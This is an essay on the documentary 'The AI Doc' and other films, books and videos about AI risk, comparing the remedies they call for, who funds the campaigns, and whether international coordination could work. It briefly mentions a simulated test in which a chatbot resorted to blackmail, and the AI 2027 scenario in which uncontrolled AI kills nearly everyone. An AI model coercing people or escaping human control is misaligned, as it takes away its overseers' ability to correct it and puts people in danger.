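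Altman describes roughly how engineers make most products safe, a method that depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. MIRI objects that this may not hold for AI, since tests on a weak system do not show what a much more capable one would do, and the first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from it. Amodei says more bluntly, "This train isn't going to stop."

Altman says in the film that he is expecting a baby in March. TechRepublic reports that he became a parent in 2025, so his interview was at least a year old when the film reached American cinemas in March 2026. Harris warns on camera that any example in the film will look clumsy by the time the film is released.

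### What the ending asks for

thezvi credits Roher with ending on a call to action when he could have finished with hopeful shots of babies. Reviewers disagree about what he calls for. The table compares the three most specific accounts, by TechRepublic, eDiscovery Today, and the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Doc* (2026).

| Remedy | TechRepublic | eDiscovery Today | Marginal Revolution |
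|---|---|---|---|
| Action between countries | Stronger international coordination | Superpowers agree on global norms for safety and deployment | Negotiations with China |
| Openness | Greater corporate transparency | An end to secrecy in private laboratories | Not mentioned |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Independent experts evaluate the models | Not mentioned |
| Liability | Legal accountability | Companies answer in law for harm their systems cause | Not mentioned |
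| Regulation | Rules that adapt as AI changes | Not listed separately | Not mentioned |
| Public involvement | Not mentioned | Sustained public pressure | A movement like the one for civil rights |
| Trade unions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A big voice in decisions |

Only action between countries appears in all three accounts, so it is the best-supported item. Transparency, liability and public pressure each appear in two. The accounts differ in quality. The eDiscovery Today piece was written the week after its author watched the film, but it discloses help from AI, which may have tidied up the list. Cowen mocks the ending in a single sentence, though mockery of this sort usually relies on real details.

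The UPI review mentions that experts offer "five direct forms of action". These may well be the five entries in the eDiscovery Today list, but the reviewer does not say what they are, and they could be things for individuals to do. The producer Daniel Kwan says the last part of the film lists ways for people to engage with AI in everyday life.

The Center for Humane Technology has published a discussion guide to the film. The organisation's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* describes the guide as questions to talk over with friends and family. Because a campaign group wrote it to prompt conversation, the guide is not conclusive evidence of what Roher and Tyrell themselves demand.

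Other viewers found no programme of action in the film. Silverstein writes that it ends by asking what we are going to do. Tallerico sees its main message as a call for people to talk about AI more and make sure those in power provide safeguards and equal access. Nonfics reduces the message to "do your part" and finds the resolution a little thin. The critic at F This Movie! (2026) concluded the opposite, that viewers can do nothing because the race is already over.

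That last reading is more reasonable than it sounds. Amodei's remark about the train is one of the most quotable in the film, and eDiscovery Today also concluded that the train cannot be stopped, only guided. But Wang has said that inevitability is a lie and that he wants audiences to say no to "the default path". Both ideas can be true if people can steer a technology but not halt it, though viewers have to work this out in the last minutes of a fast film.

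None of the accounts of the ending mentions a ban, a pause, a limit on how powerful AI systems may become, or verification. Cowen's "negotiations with China" could lead to limits on both sides, or only to a joint statement of good intentions. The film seems to go only as far as the start of talks, the stage at which the diplomats in *The Wandering Earth II* sit down to negotiate.

### What other organisations added

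Viewers who searched for the film afterwards could easily find more detailed demands than the film makes. MIRI's guide goes through the film question by question, then goes far beyond it by calling for a long-term international ban on developing AI smarter than humans. MIRI thinks inspectors could verify the ban by tracking the specialised equipment that the most advanced AI needs, since only a few firms make it. MIRI also partly disagrees with the film. Several people in the film complain that companies do too little safety testing. MIRI agrees but holds that no amount of testing would make superintelligence safe at present. Two of MIRI's staff gave interviews for the film, but the institute had no part in making it.

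The Center for Humane Technology is much closer to the production, which makes its demands harder to tell apart from the film's. Its founders appear on screen, and the film grew out of conversations with them. On a page headed with the film's title, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, it asks people who have just watched what they will do now. Then it offers seven principles of its own:

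- Companies should build AI safely and openly, and test products before release.
- They owe the public a duty of care, with the same liability as other industries.
- Designers should put human well-being first and not make AI seem human.
- AI should not take away meaningful work and dignity.
- AI should not come at the expense of people's rights and freedom.
- Countries should agree on limits to AI.
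- Power over AI should be spread across society.

Several of these, including the ones on liability and international limits, match what reviewers heard in the film. The rule against making AI seem human does not appear in any of the three accounts in the table. The Center also argues for international limits differently from MIRI. It warns that without them people could use AI to spy on, manipulate and destabilise societies, and it does not mention extinction in that argument. A government could accept the Center's principle and still allow companies to build superintelligence, which MIRI's ban would forbid.

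The film has a website for people who want to get involved, and USC School of Cinematic Arts' *The AI Doc*, a notice for a free campus screening, directs viewers to it. Kwan, Wang and others who worked on the film also started the Creators Coalition on AI, which brings together people in the film industry. They began by asking the leaders of the industry's labour unions what worried them. This fits the role for trade unions that Cowen noticed, but the coalition's aims are separate from the film's and concern only one industry.

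### How the film was made

The film follows a worried father looking for answers, but the project began before he joined it. Kwan and Wang had just made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which went on to win seven Oscars. Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast during the pandemic, and the two arranged to meet the center's founders, Harris and Aza Raskin. Not long after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Harris and Raskin contacted Kwan and Wang to ask how much they knew about AI.

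On the same podcast, in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the producers said that at first they did not know whether they would make a documentary or a drama. They only wanted as many people as possible to understand what was coming. Kwan brought in Tremper, a comedy writer and journalist, by sending him a talk on AI that Harris and Raskin had given.

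They asked Roher to direct. He had recently made *Navalny*, the Oscar-winning documentary about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and according to Silverstein he first refused with an obscenity. Roher had been unsettled by his own experiments with ChatGPT, and he and Tyrell were each expecting a first child. The children were born a week apart. The producers say they had themselves moved from fear to hope to a mixture of both, and wanted to take the audience through the same change. The film's account of Roher making up his mind therefore follows a structure that several people designed, although his anxiety need not be any less real for this.

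The producers hoped to be first and planned to finish in nine months, but the film took two and a half years. Tremper did background interviews with more than a hundred people and found confidential sources at every major AI laboratory, and the team filmed over forty interviews. Because AI kept changing, the filmmakers focused on what would still be true in several years, such as how the technology works and what motivates the companies. This probably helps explain why the ending is so general, since a proposal for a particular law or treaty could have been out of date before the premiere.

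The filmmakers also kept party politics out. Tremper wanted conservatives and liberals to feel equally welcome, and Kwan feared that AI would become one more subject on which Americans are too divided to act, leaving companies to do as they like. Kwan thinks no other crisis can be solved until people get better at communicating and coordinating. Harris said coordination was the story behind the film, because people who disagreed about AI had to make something together. These are the filmmakers' hopes, and viewers might not see them on screen.

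Avoiding politics makes the film less useful to viewers who want to help. Treaties and liability laws need politicians' votes, so these viewers would benefit from knowing which politicians support such measures and which oppose them. Cowen's objection is more basic, because he expects the national security establishment to make the final decisions whatever a public movement wants.

Tremper ended each interview by asking how the team could ruin a documentary about AI. Some people warned him against making a film about killer robots, and others against forgetting that AI might be mostly hype. Wang describes the film as a first date, meant to get people interested enough for a second one. Nonfics agrees that it suits beginners better than people who already follow the subject.

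Roher and Tyrell gave the film a handmade look with Roher's paintings and Tyrell's stop-motion animation. A recurring image of a mountain represents Roher's anxiety.

### Release and reception

The distributor Focus Features bought the worldwide rights in October 2024. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March, with some screenings the evening before. It runs 104 minutes.

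Organisations concerned about AI worked to fill those cinemas. MIRI urged its newsletter readers to buy tickets for the opening weekend, because strong early sales lead more cinemas to show a film and keep it on for longer. It also suggested holding viewing parties and buying out whole cinemas, for which it might contribute money. The producers had set up a contact form for the purpose. The Center for Humane Technology asked supporters to bring friends, family and colleagues, and a feature carried by the Lethbridge Herald (2026) quotes Harris as wanting people to come with their church group or their business. Group viewing was encouraged partly because test audiences had liked seeing the film with others.

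Box-office trackers recorded ticket sales of about $1.3 million, which may cover only the first few days. At $10 to $15 each, that is roughly 90,000 to 130,000 tickets. Some may have gone to people answering the appeals, so the total is a poor measure of how many Americans were curious about AI. Cowen went on a weekend and counted five other people in the cinema.

Streaming made the film available to far more people. It was on Peacock, an American streaming service, by the end of May, and on Netflix by mid-September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people can now see it. That figure measures access, and the Center doesn't report how many people watched. One reader in Australia replied that the film was missing from Amazon Prime there and that the YouTube link did not work.

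Critics mostly liked the film, but without great enthusiasm. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of 57 reviews are positive, but the average rating is 7.4 out of 10. Metacritic gives it a weighted average of 65 out of 100 from ten reviews. Tallerico praised it for getting people to ask why they aren't talking about the danger more. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) criticized it for false balance, calling it an "Unproductive Both-Sides Documentary". Screen Daily (2026) called its attempt to make the subject personal disappointing.

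People with strong views on AI liked the film more than some film critics did. thezvi, who takes extinction risk very seriously, called it brilliant, and MIRI put it in the same class as its own leaders' bestselling book on superintelligence. Cowen, who is much less worried, found it better and smarter than he had expected. Part of the reason must be that each camp got to make its case in its own words. The film also ends with a call for talks without specifying what the parties should agree to, which probably made it easier to please everyone.

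## What do other documentaries, books and online videos ask for?

Most popular works about AI risk, including *The AI Doc*, describe the danger in far more detail than the remedy. The exceptions mostly come from campaigners. The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) calls for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, with air strikes as a last resort. The other documentaries rarely ask for more than safeguards or attention, though the director of *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) wants people to stop using AI altogether.

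### Two demands for a treaty

Like MIRI's guide to *The AI Doc*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of a superintelligence whose goals its developers could not choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book and both work at MIRI, blame the companies racing to build superintelligence. But they don't think a more careful company would do any better, because nobody yet knows how to build it safely, so their remedy has to bind everyone.

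The proposal is also unusually specific. Governments would gather the most advanced AI chips in places that international monitors could watch. The suggested threshold is low, about eight of the best chips of 2024, and owning more than that without monitoring would be illegal. Publishing research into more efficient AI methods would also be illegal, because it would let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips. If a country began building a large unmonitored data centre, the other powers would ask it to stop, then threaten it, and finally destroy the data centre, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

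In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Émile Torres objects that this would risk killing billions of people in a nuclear war. The objection is fair, because although Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a believable threat would make the strike unnecessary, a threat works only if the people making it are prepared to carry it out. Torres is less fair to the book's main claim, misstating it as a prediction that everyone will "die instantly" if anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to AI built "using anything remotely like current techniques", which leaves room for someone to find a safer method during the halt.

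How extreme the plan seems depends mostly on how likely you think extinction is. Someone who put the risk at 1% might still want monitors and limits on chips, but would struggle to defend bombing a nuclear-armed country.

*Slaughterbots* is about small armed drones, not superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises a face, flies at the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers soon release swarms of these drones on American politicians and students who have shared a political video. Russell then tells viewers that the technology already exists and that there is still time to stop such weapons.

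Unlike Skynet, the drones in *Slaughterbots* do exactly what their owners want. The film blames the people who sell and use them, and the governments that have not outlawed them. The Future of Life Institute, which presented the film at United Nations talks in 2017, wants countries to ban weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. But the film doesn't say who would check that they comply. This is a serious omission, because a legal drone and an illegal one may differ only in their software.

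The two treaties would barely overlap. A ban on killer drones would not stop any AI company from building a superintelligence. Killer drones need very little computing power, so a halt to superintelligence would not stop them either.

### Documentaries that mostly warn

Chris Paine's 78-minute documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) covers topics from military drones to automated fake news. In its best-known passage, Elon Musk says that a human dictator eventually dies but that a superintelligence could become an "immortal dictator from which we can never escape". Musk says the least frightening future he can think of is one with widespread access to AI, so that no single company or small group controls it.

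Musk's remedy of giving everyone access to superintelligence is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Wide access helps if the danger is that the wrong people will own a superintelligence, but if nobody can control one, it creates more chances for something to go wrong. Musk co-founded OpenAI with roughly this aim and has since started a rival, xAI, which is some evidence that his remedy easily turns into a race.

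Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019), a Norwegian documentary, is more concerned with surveillance and political power. It discusses Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data for political campaigns, and Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, warns in the film of "infinitely stable dictatorships". Schei asks whether algorithms made by technology companies, governments and the arms industry already rule people's lives. The film raises this question much better than it proposes remedies, which are hard to name when the governments that would have to regulate the companies are among those it blames.

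The most recent of these films, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, premiered at New York's Tribeca Festival in June 2026. New York Theater's *AI* (2026) reports that Holt got the title by asking a chatbot for something catchy. Over two hours, Holt tells the history of AI mainly through Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now warns about what they may become. Hinton describes AI as a new kind of being and asks how many examples there are of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

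Holt is more interested in the builders. In Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc*, he says that whoever wins the race will be the most powerful company, entity or individual ever seen, or at least that the competitors think so. TheWrap's *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* (2026) similarly concludes that the people who made and spread AI may be scarier than the technology.

Late in the film, Megan Garcia describes the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued, and the two sides settled in January 2026. Character.AI has since added safeguards for minors. Holt sees the case as an ordinary failure of product safety, in which the company put speed before safeguards.

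Her story suggests a specific remedy, making companies legally responsible for the harm their products do. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and needs a survivor to bring it, so it doesn't address Hinton's fear. Holt doesn't seem to press the demand anyway. TheWrap found little in the film about what comes next. Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* says the film strongly implies a need for "some serious guardrails", which could mean almost anything. In *Tribeca Film Festival 2026*, Hayes (2026) is tired of hearing that "we must decide" and "we must understand", and replies, "Well don't let me stop you." The complaint is fair because "we" could mean governments, companies or the people in the cinema.

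### Why *Ghost in the Machine* leads to refusal

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* began after OpenAI invited her to join a group of artists testing Sora, its video generator. She found that Sora kept producing racist and sexualised images that nobody had asked for. In *The gen AI Kool-Aid tastes like eugenics*, she told Pulliam-Moore that when she reported this, the reply was that raising it was "very cringe" and that nothing could be done. She started calling researchers to find out why, and those calls became the film.

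Her answer goes back to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. He wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and he developed statistical methods for measuring and ranking people. His follower Karl Pearson extended these methods, and machine learning still depends on some of them. The film also shows William Shockley, who helped bring the silicon chip industry to California, proposing on television to pay people to be sterilised. None of these men's views were secret, as Adams (2026) points out in *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, but Veatch adds the connection between them.

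She also links superintelligence to eugenics. In KPBS's *'Ghost in the Machine' explores AI's roots in eugenics*, she says the "general" in "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI with a human range of abilities, comes from attempts to give every person a single intelligence score and then link the scores to race.

The film's argument for refusing AI builds on this account in several steps. It starts from the claim that if intelligence is not a single quantity, a machine cannot have more of it than everyone else, so superintelligence is a fantasy. Veatch told shirin anlen and Kat Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that the idea of a thinking computer replacing humanity is "a lie". If so, people who promise superintelligence and people who fear it are both advertising the companies' products. Veatch calls them "two sides of the same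 coin" in Computer Weekly's *Challenging AI hype narratives with director Valerie Veatch*.

The remaining concern is the business as it runs now. Data workers in Kenya do jobs that damage their mental health, data centres use up local water, and software helps police forces and armies sort people. A treaty on superintelligence would leave all of this legal while forbidding something that, on this view, cannot exist. It would also lend official support to the companies' claims about their own power. Refusal makes more sense because the companies need customers and public approval, and the public can withhold both. Veatch says "we can just flat-out stop using it".

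Dan McQuillan, a computing lecturer interviewed for the film, goes as far as this. Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* reports that he regards the hope of keeping the technology and regulating away the harm as one of several "comforting narratives" that the industry can absorb. Not everyone in the film goes that far. At the premiere Emily Bender, a linguist who also appears in *The AI Doc*, asked for stronger regulation and labour protections. The demand to reject AI is clearer in Veatch's interviews than on screen. TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) took the film to endorse that demand, while Giannini (2026) saw no call to action at the end.

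The film and Pulliam-Moore's article both trace logistic regression to eugenics, but the link is weaker than it sounds. Pearson did a great deal for the theory of correlation, while logistic regression owes its modern form largely to later statisticians. Joseph Berkson introduced the logit model, its usual basis, in 1944, eight years after Pearson died. Even a direct link to eugenics would prove little about whether a method works. Doctors use correlation to test drugs, and its origins don't make the results wrong.

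The step about superintelligence has a more serious flaw, because superintelligence in the usual sense does not require a single scale of intelligence. A machine could be better than humans at chemistry, persuasion and programming for three unrelated reasons. Veatch also says that AI systems won't create any new ideas. That claim was already hard to defend by June 2026, when Variety mentioned in passing that AI had solved nearly impossible mathematics problems.

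Her evidence about data workers and water does not depend on any of this, but a boycott is a limited remedy. Viewers can cancel a chatbot subscription, but that will not affect a police force or an army, and someone whose benefits depend on an algorithm usually has no way to refuse it. Bender's regulations would probably achieve more than a boycott against the uses of AI that Veatch seems to find most disturbing.

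### The AI 2027 video and ControlAI's YouTube campaign

*AI 2027* is an online scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional company uses AI to speed up its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival, and ends up with systems whose goals nobody can check. In one ending, the company carries on and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge. As in *The AI Doc*, the danger comes partly from the machines and partly from the race.

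The most popular video version of the AI 2027 scenario is *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (80,000 Hours, 2025) says the makers wanted the public to join the conversation and some viewers to consider working on AI risk. This is a modest request, given that humanity may die out within a few years in the video's story. In December, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but admitted it was not sure what.

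Commenters complained that the video was speculative, alarmist and too keen on America against China. Another objection is that it doesn't make clear how far the dates depend on the authors' own guesses. More generally, each extra detail in a story makes it more vivid, and so easier to believe, but less likely to happen exactly as described.

Kokotajlo's team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, the proposal missing from the video. He discusses it, including how the United States and China could agree to slow down, in a podcast episode recorded in July 2026 and introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

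The British nonprofit ControlAI (2026) calls for national laws against developing superintelligence, followed by international agreements like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, with inspections and sanctions. It holds that the main obstacle is ignorance, since most lawmakers it meets have never heard the danger described in plain terms. It therefore pays popular YouTubers to explain the danger.

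One of the resulting videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes several such arrangements, including a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow*. The immediate request is small. Viewers can write to lawmakers through ControlAI's online tool, and they don't need an opinion about inspections to do so. The Inquirer also reports that some videos with this kind of backing discuss how fast AI is improving or odd behaviour in existing systems instead of extinction.

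### How many people watched, and at what cost?

Nearly all the audience figures come from the people who made or paid for the videos. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to compare channels independently, using YouTube's data and asking creators what they had spent.

| Video | Views | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 8.9 million by December 2025, over 10 million by March 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
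| The same channel's video on Grok, xAI's chatbot, calling itself MechaHitler | 2.7 million by December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| A *SciShow* episode that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Another paid collaboration with ControlAI | 1.6 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 | Just over 8,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
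| Three FLI videos, on slaughterbots and nuclear war | About 12 million together | A reader's comment on Abramovitch and Chen |

The gap between ControlAI's own channel and its collaborations explains why campaigners pay creators. 80,000 Hours reached its audience without paying creators, and had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video. It spent about $160,000 on that video, including staff time, which comes to just under 2 cents per view, or 11 cents per hour watched. The average viewer watched about ten minutes, or 29% of the running time. Abramovitch and Chen put the cost lower, at $126,000.

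Their own measure multiplies the minutes people watched by three scores and divides the result by the money spent. The scores are for how influential the audience is, how well the video gets its message across, and how closely the message matches the values of the person doing the calculation. Good channels deliver 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar, while a Super Bowl advert would deliver about 24, not counting the cost of making it.

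These numbers are sensitive to data errors and personal judgment. One creator replied that the data on his short videos were wrong by a factor of ten, and that correcting them raised his score from 18 to 389. The last of the three scores is openly a matter of taste, so a donor who dislikes calls for a pause can give a lower score to any video that makes one. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues, more fundamentally, that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. 80,000 Hours concedes that it lacks good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards.

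ControlAI does count actions. By its own figures, more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five each. It later raised the total to 195,000. ControlAI doesn't say how many of these people came from a video, and some may have come from its large mailing list. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won it between five and ten supporters in Parliament, or at least a thousand emails for each supporter. ControlAI's face-to-face briefings seem to have worked far better.

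### Who pays for the campaigns?

FLI has funded 30 video and social media projects since it started a programme for them in 2025. Its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in California supports experienced creators for eight weeks, provided 60% of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, told Abramovitch and Chen that it had received about $4.4 million in grants.

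Much of the wider movement's money comes from technology investors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both were early investors in Anthropic. Opponents argue that the campaign therefore serves Anthropic by promoting rules that would hurt its rivals more. Kokotajlo denies that advocates are trying to help AI companies, but he worries that many are too close to the companies to propose anything that would seriously hurt them.

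The industry has its own campaign. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump have backed super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. One is a $100 million super PAC, according to the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. According to AI Directory's summary of a WIRED report, Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a super PAC, has paid for influencers' posts. In April 2026 the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle stood in front of an American flag and told her followers that the country should invest in "American-made AI". The campaign also encourages concern about China and argues that America should respond by going faster, which *AI 2027* and *The AI Doc* warn against.

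The documentaries had more varied backers. Musk paid for a weekend of free streaming of *Do You Trust This Computer?*, in which he is a prominent interviewee. Two British production companies made Holt's film. Veatch paid for hers herself, with some grant money for archive footage, after every company she approached said it had an exciting AI project of its own. Before the Sundance premiere, she told anlen and Cizek that films critical of technology are difficult to fund, but that this might change within a year. However, ITVS lists her film, *Ghost in the Machine*, among newly funded projects, and it premiered on American public television on 14 September 2026.

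Who paid for a video helps explain why it was made but is a poor guide to whether it is right. Anyone can check a claim about how developers train chatbots, and it is equally true whether ControlAI or Meta paid for the video. Sponsorship probably has more influence on what a video leaves out, which is usually the other side's remedy. It doesn't always decide what the presenter thinks, though: Hank Green, the host behind *SciShow*, took ControlAI's money and still says he leans towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us".

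A creator can also slant a video without a sponsor's help. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about the Anthropic test in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but the test was a simulation and nobody died. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses AI's opponents of surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against it. Spartz instead learned which title worked from how the video performed on YouTube.

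### From personal choices to a treaty

The table arranges the demands by how many people or governments would have to act together. *iHuman* is missing because it makes no clear demand.

| Level | Demand | Who must act | Who would check | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | Stop using AI | Everyone who uses it | Nobody | *Ghost in the Machine* and its director |
| Personal choice | Join the debate or work on AI risk | Viewers | Nobody | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* |
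| Personal choice | Write to lawmakers | Voters | ControlAI counts the messages | ControlAI's campaign |
| Company promises | Put safeguards in before release | AI companies | Not stated | *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, as some viewers read it |
| Company promises | Give everyone access to AI | AI companies | Not stated | Musk in *Do You Trust This Computer?* |
| National policy | Invest in American AI and stay ahead of China | The United States | Not stated | Influencers paid by Build American AI |
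| National law | Regulate AI and protect workers | Each government | Not stated | Bender, after the premiere of *Ghost in the Machine* |
| National law | Forbid the development of superintelligence | Each government | Not stated | ControlAI |
| Treaty | Ban weapons that select and attack people by themselves | All governments | Not stated | *Slaughterbots* |
| Treaty | Forbid superintelligence everywhere | A coalition of countries | Inspectors, backed by sanctions | ControlAI |
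| Treaty | Halt superintelligence, monitor chips and restrict research | All governments | International monitors, backed by force | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

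## Why do these works call for coordination between countries, and would it work?

Most works that call for an international agreement on AI argue that everyone in the AI race would be safer if they all stopped, but nobody wants to stop alone. The argument holds up fairly well if the risk of catastrophe is more than a few per cent. However, it is better at explaining why an agreement would last than how rivals would reach one, because each still needs a reason to believe the others will stop. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what anyone builds.

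### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Each developer, whether a company or a country, is afraid of losing the race.
2. No developer can end the race by dropping out, because the others will carry on.
3. If anyone builds superintelligence before people know how to control it, everyone may lose, including the winner.
4. So the developers should all stop together, under an agreement that covers every one of them.

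Much of the evidence for the first two steps comes from the people running the companies. In its guide to *The AI Doc*, MIRI notes that several chief executives say they would pause if they could, but don't expect other companies to do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, says Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in building superintelligence because others would build it without him. These statements are convenient for people who want to carry on, since they put the blame on rivals.

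But the second step doesn't depend on whether the executives mean it. Scher and his co-authors at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years, so they want an agreement that eventually covers every country.

People disagree most about the third step. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers from top AI conferences what would happen if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most put the chance lower, and all were guessing about a machine nobody had built. But the argument doesn't require certainty, and a simple game shows roughly how much risk it does require.

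### The race as a game

Leaving catastrophe aside for now, suppose two governments each choose either to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

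Now suppose that if either government races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −10. A government racing alone gets 4 if there is no catastrophe and −10 if there is, for an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

| What the governments do | No risk of catastrophe | Risk *p* | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
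| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 4 − 14*p* for the racer, 1 − 11*p* for the other | 1.2 for the racer, −1.2 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 − 12*p* each | −0.4 each |

If the other government holds back, holding back is better when 3 is more than 4 − 14*p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%. If the risk from racing is in that range, a government has a selfish reason to keep an agreement that the other side is keeping.

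But if the other government is already racing, racing is the better choice in this game at any risk short of certainty. At a 20% risk, racing scores −0.4 and holding back scores −1.2. Both results are bad, but the catastrophe threatens a government even if it holds back, so it may as well try to win.

The governments can therefore settle into either of two situations, both racing or both holding back. This kind of game is called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies it to superintelligence, arguing that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe others will.

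Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, told the American news programme Democracy Now! (2026) that the race changes as soon as "the fear of all of us losing" is bigger than "the fear of me losing to you". He is partly right, because enough shared fear removes the temptation to break an agreement. But that fear doesn't produce an agreement, since two frightened governments will both race if each expects the other to.

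The more governments fear catastrophe, the less they need to trust each other. Holding back is the better bet when the chance that the rival will also hold back is above (1 − *p*)/13*p*, where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. That chance has to be at least 69% if the risk is 10%, but only 31% if the risk is 20%. A very worried government could hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it would still want some evidence about what the rival is doing.

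Each side also has to know that the other is worried. If Washington thinks the risk is 20% and Beijing thinks it is 2%, Beijing would gain by racing while Washington held back, and Washington could work this out. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Harris credited the film with creating "common knowledge", meaning that people know about a danger and also know that others know. Common knowledge is closer than fear to what coordination requires. But Washington learns very little about Beijing's beliefs from a film shown in American cinemas.

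### How much depends on the assumptions

The game is heavily simplified. Its two players choose once and at the same moment, agree on the risk, and would suffer equally from a catastrophe. Holding back is perfectly safe in the game. The catastrophe's score of −10 is also arbitrary. If it were −100, a risk of about 1% would be enough to make holding back the better choice when the other player also holds back.

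The most important assumption is that a second racer adds no risk. Suppose instead that one government racing alone creates a 20% risk of disaster, but two racing each other cut corners and raise it to 36%, the total if each has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. Joining the race would then score −2.32, against −1.2 for holding back. A frightened government should hold back whatever its rival did, and Harris would be completely right. If the rival is racing, holding back becomes the better choice once the combined risk exceeds about 27%.

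If the danger from superintelligence comes from haste, competition makes it worse. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a careful company would do no better than a careless one. If they are right, the first superintelligence would be about equally dangerous however many people were racing to build it.

Published models disagree for similar reasons. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), each side gets 5 if both hold back, while a lone racer gets only 3 and its rival gets 0, so neither side has a reason to break an agreement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how much the rivalry matters. In this model, a country that pauses alone always loses security, so every country races and spends too little on safety.

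Catastrophe doesn't appear in that formula because the model treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. The prisoner's dilemma therefore results from the choice of formula and isn't evidence that governments should race. The dilemma may still better predict what they will do, since governments often put off dealing with dangers that seem distant.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

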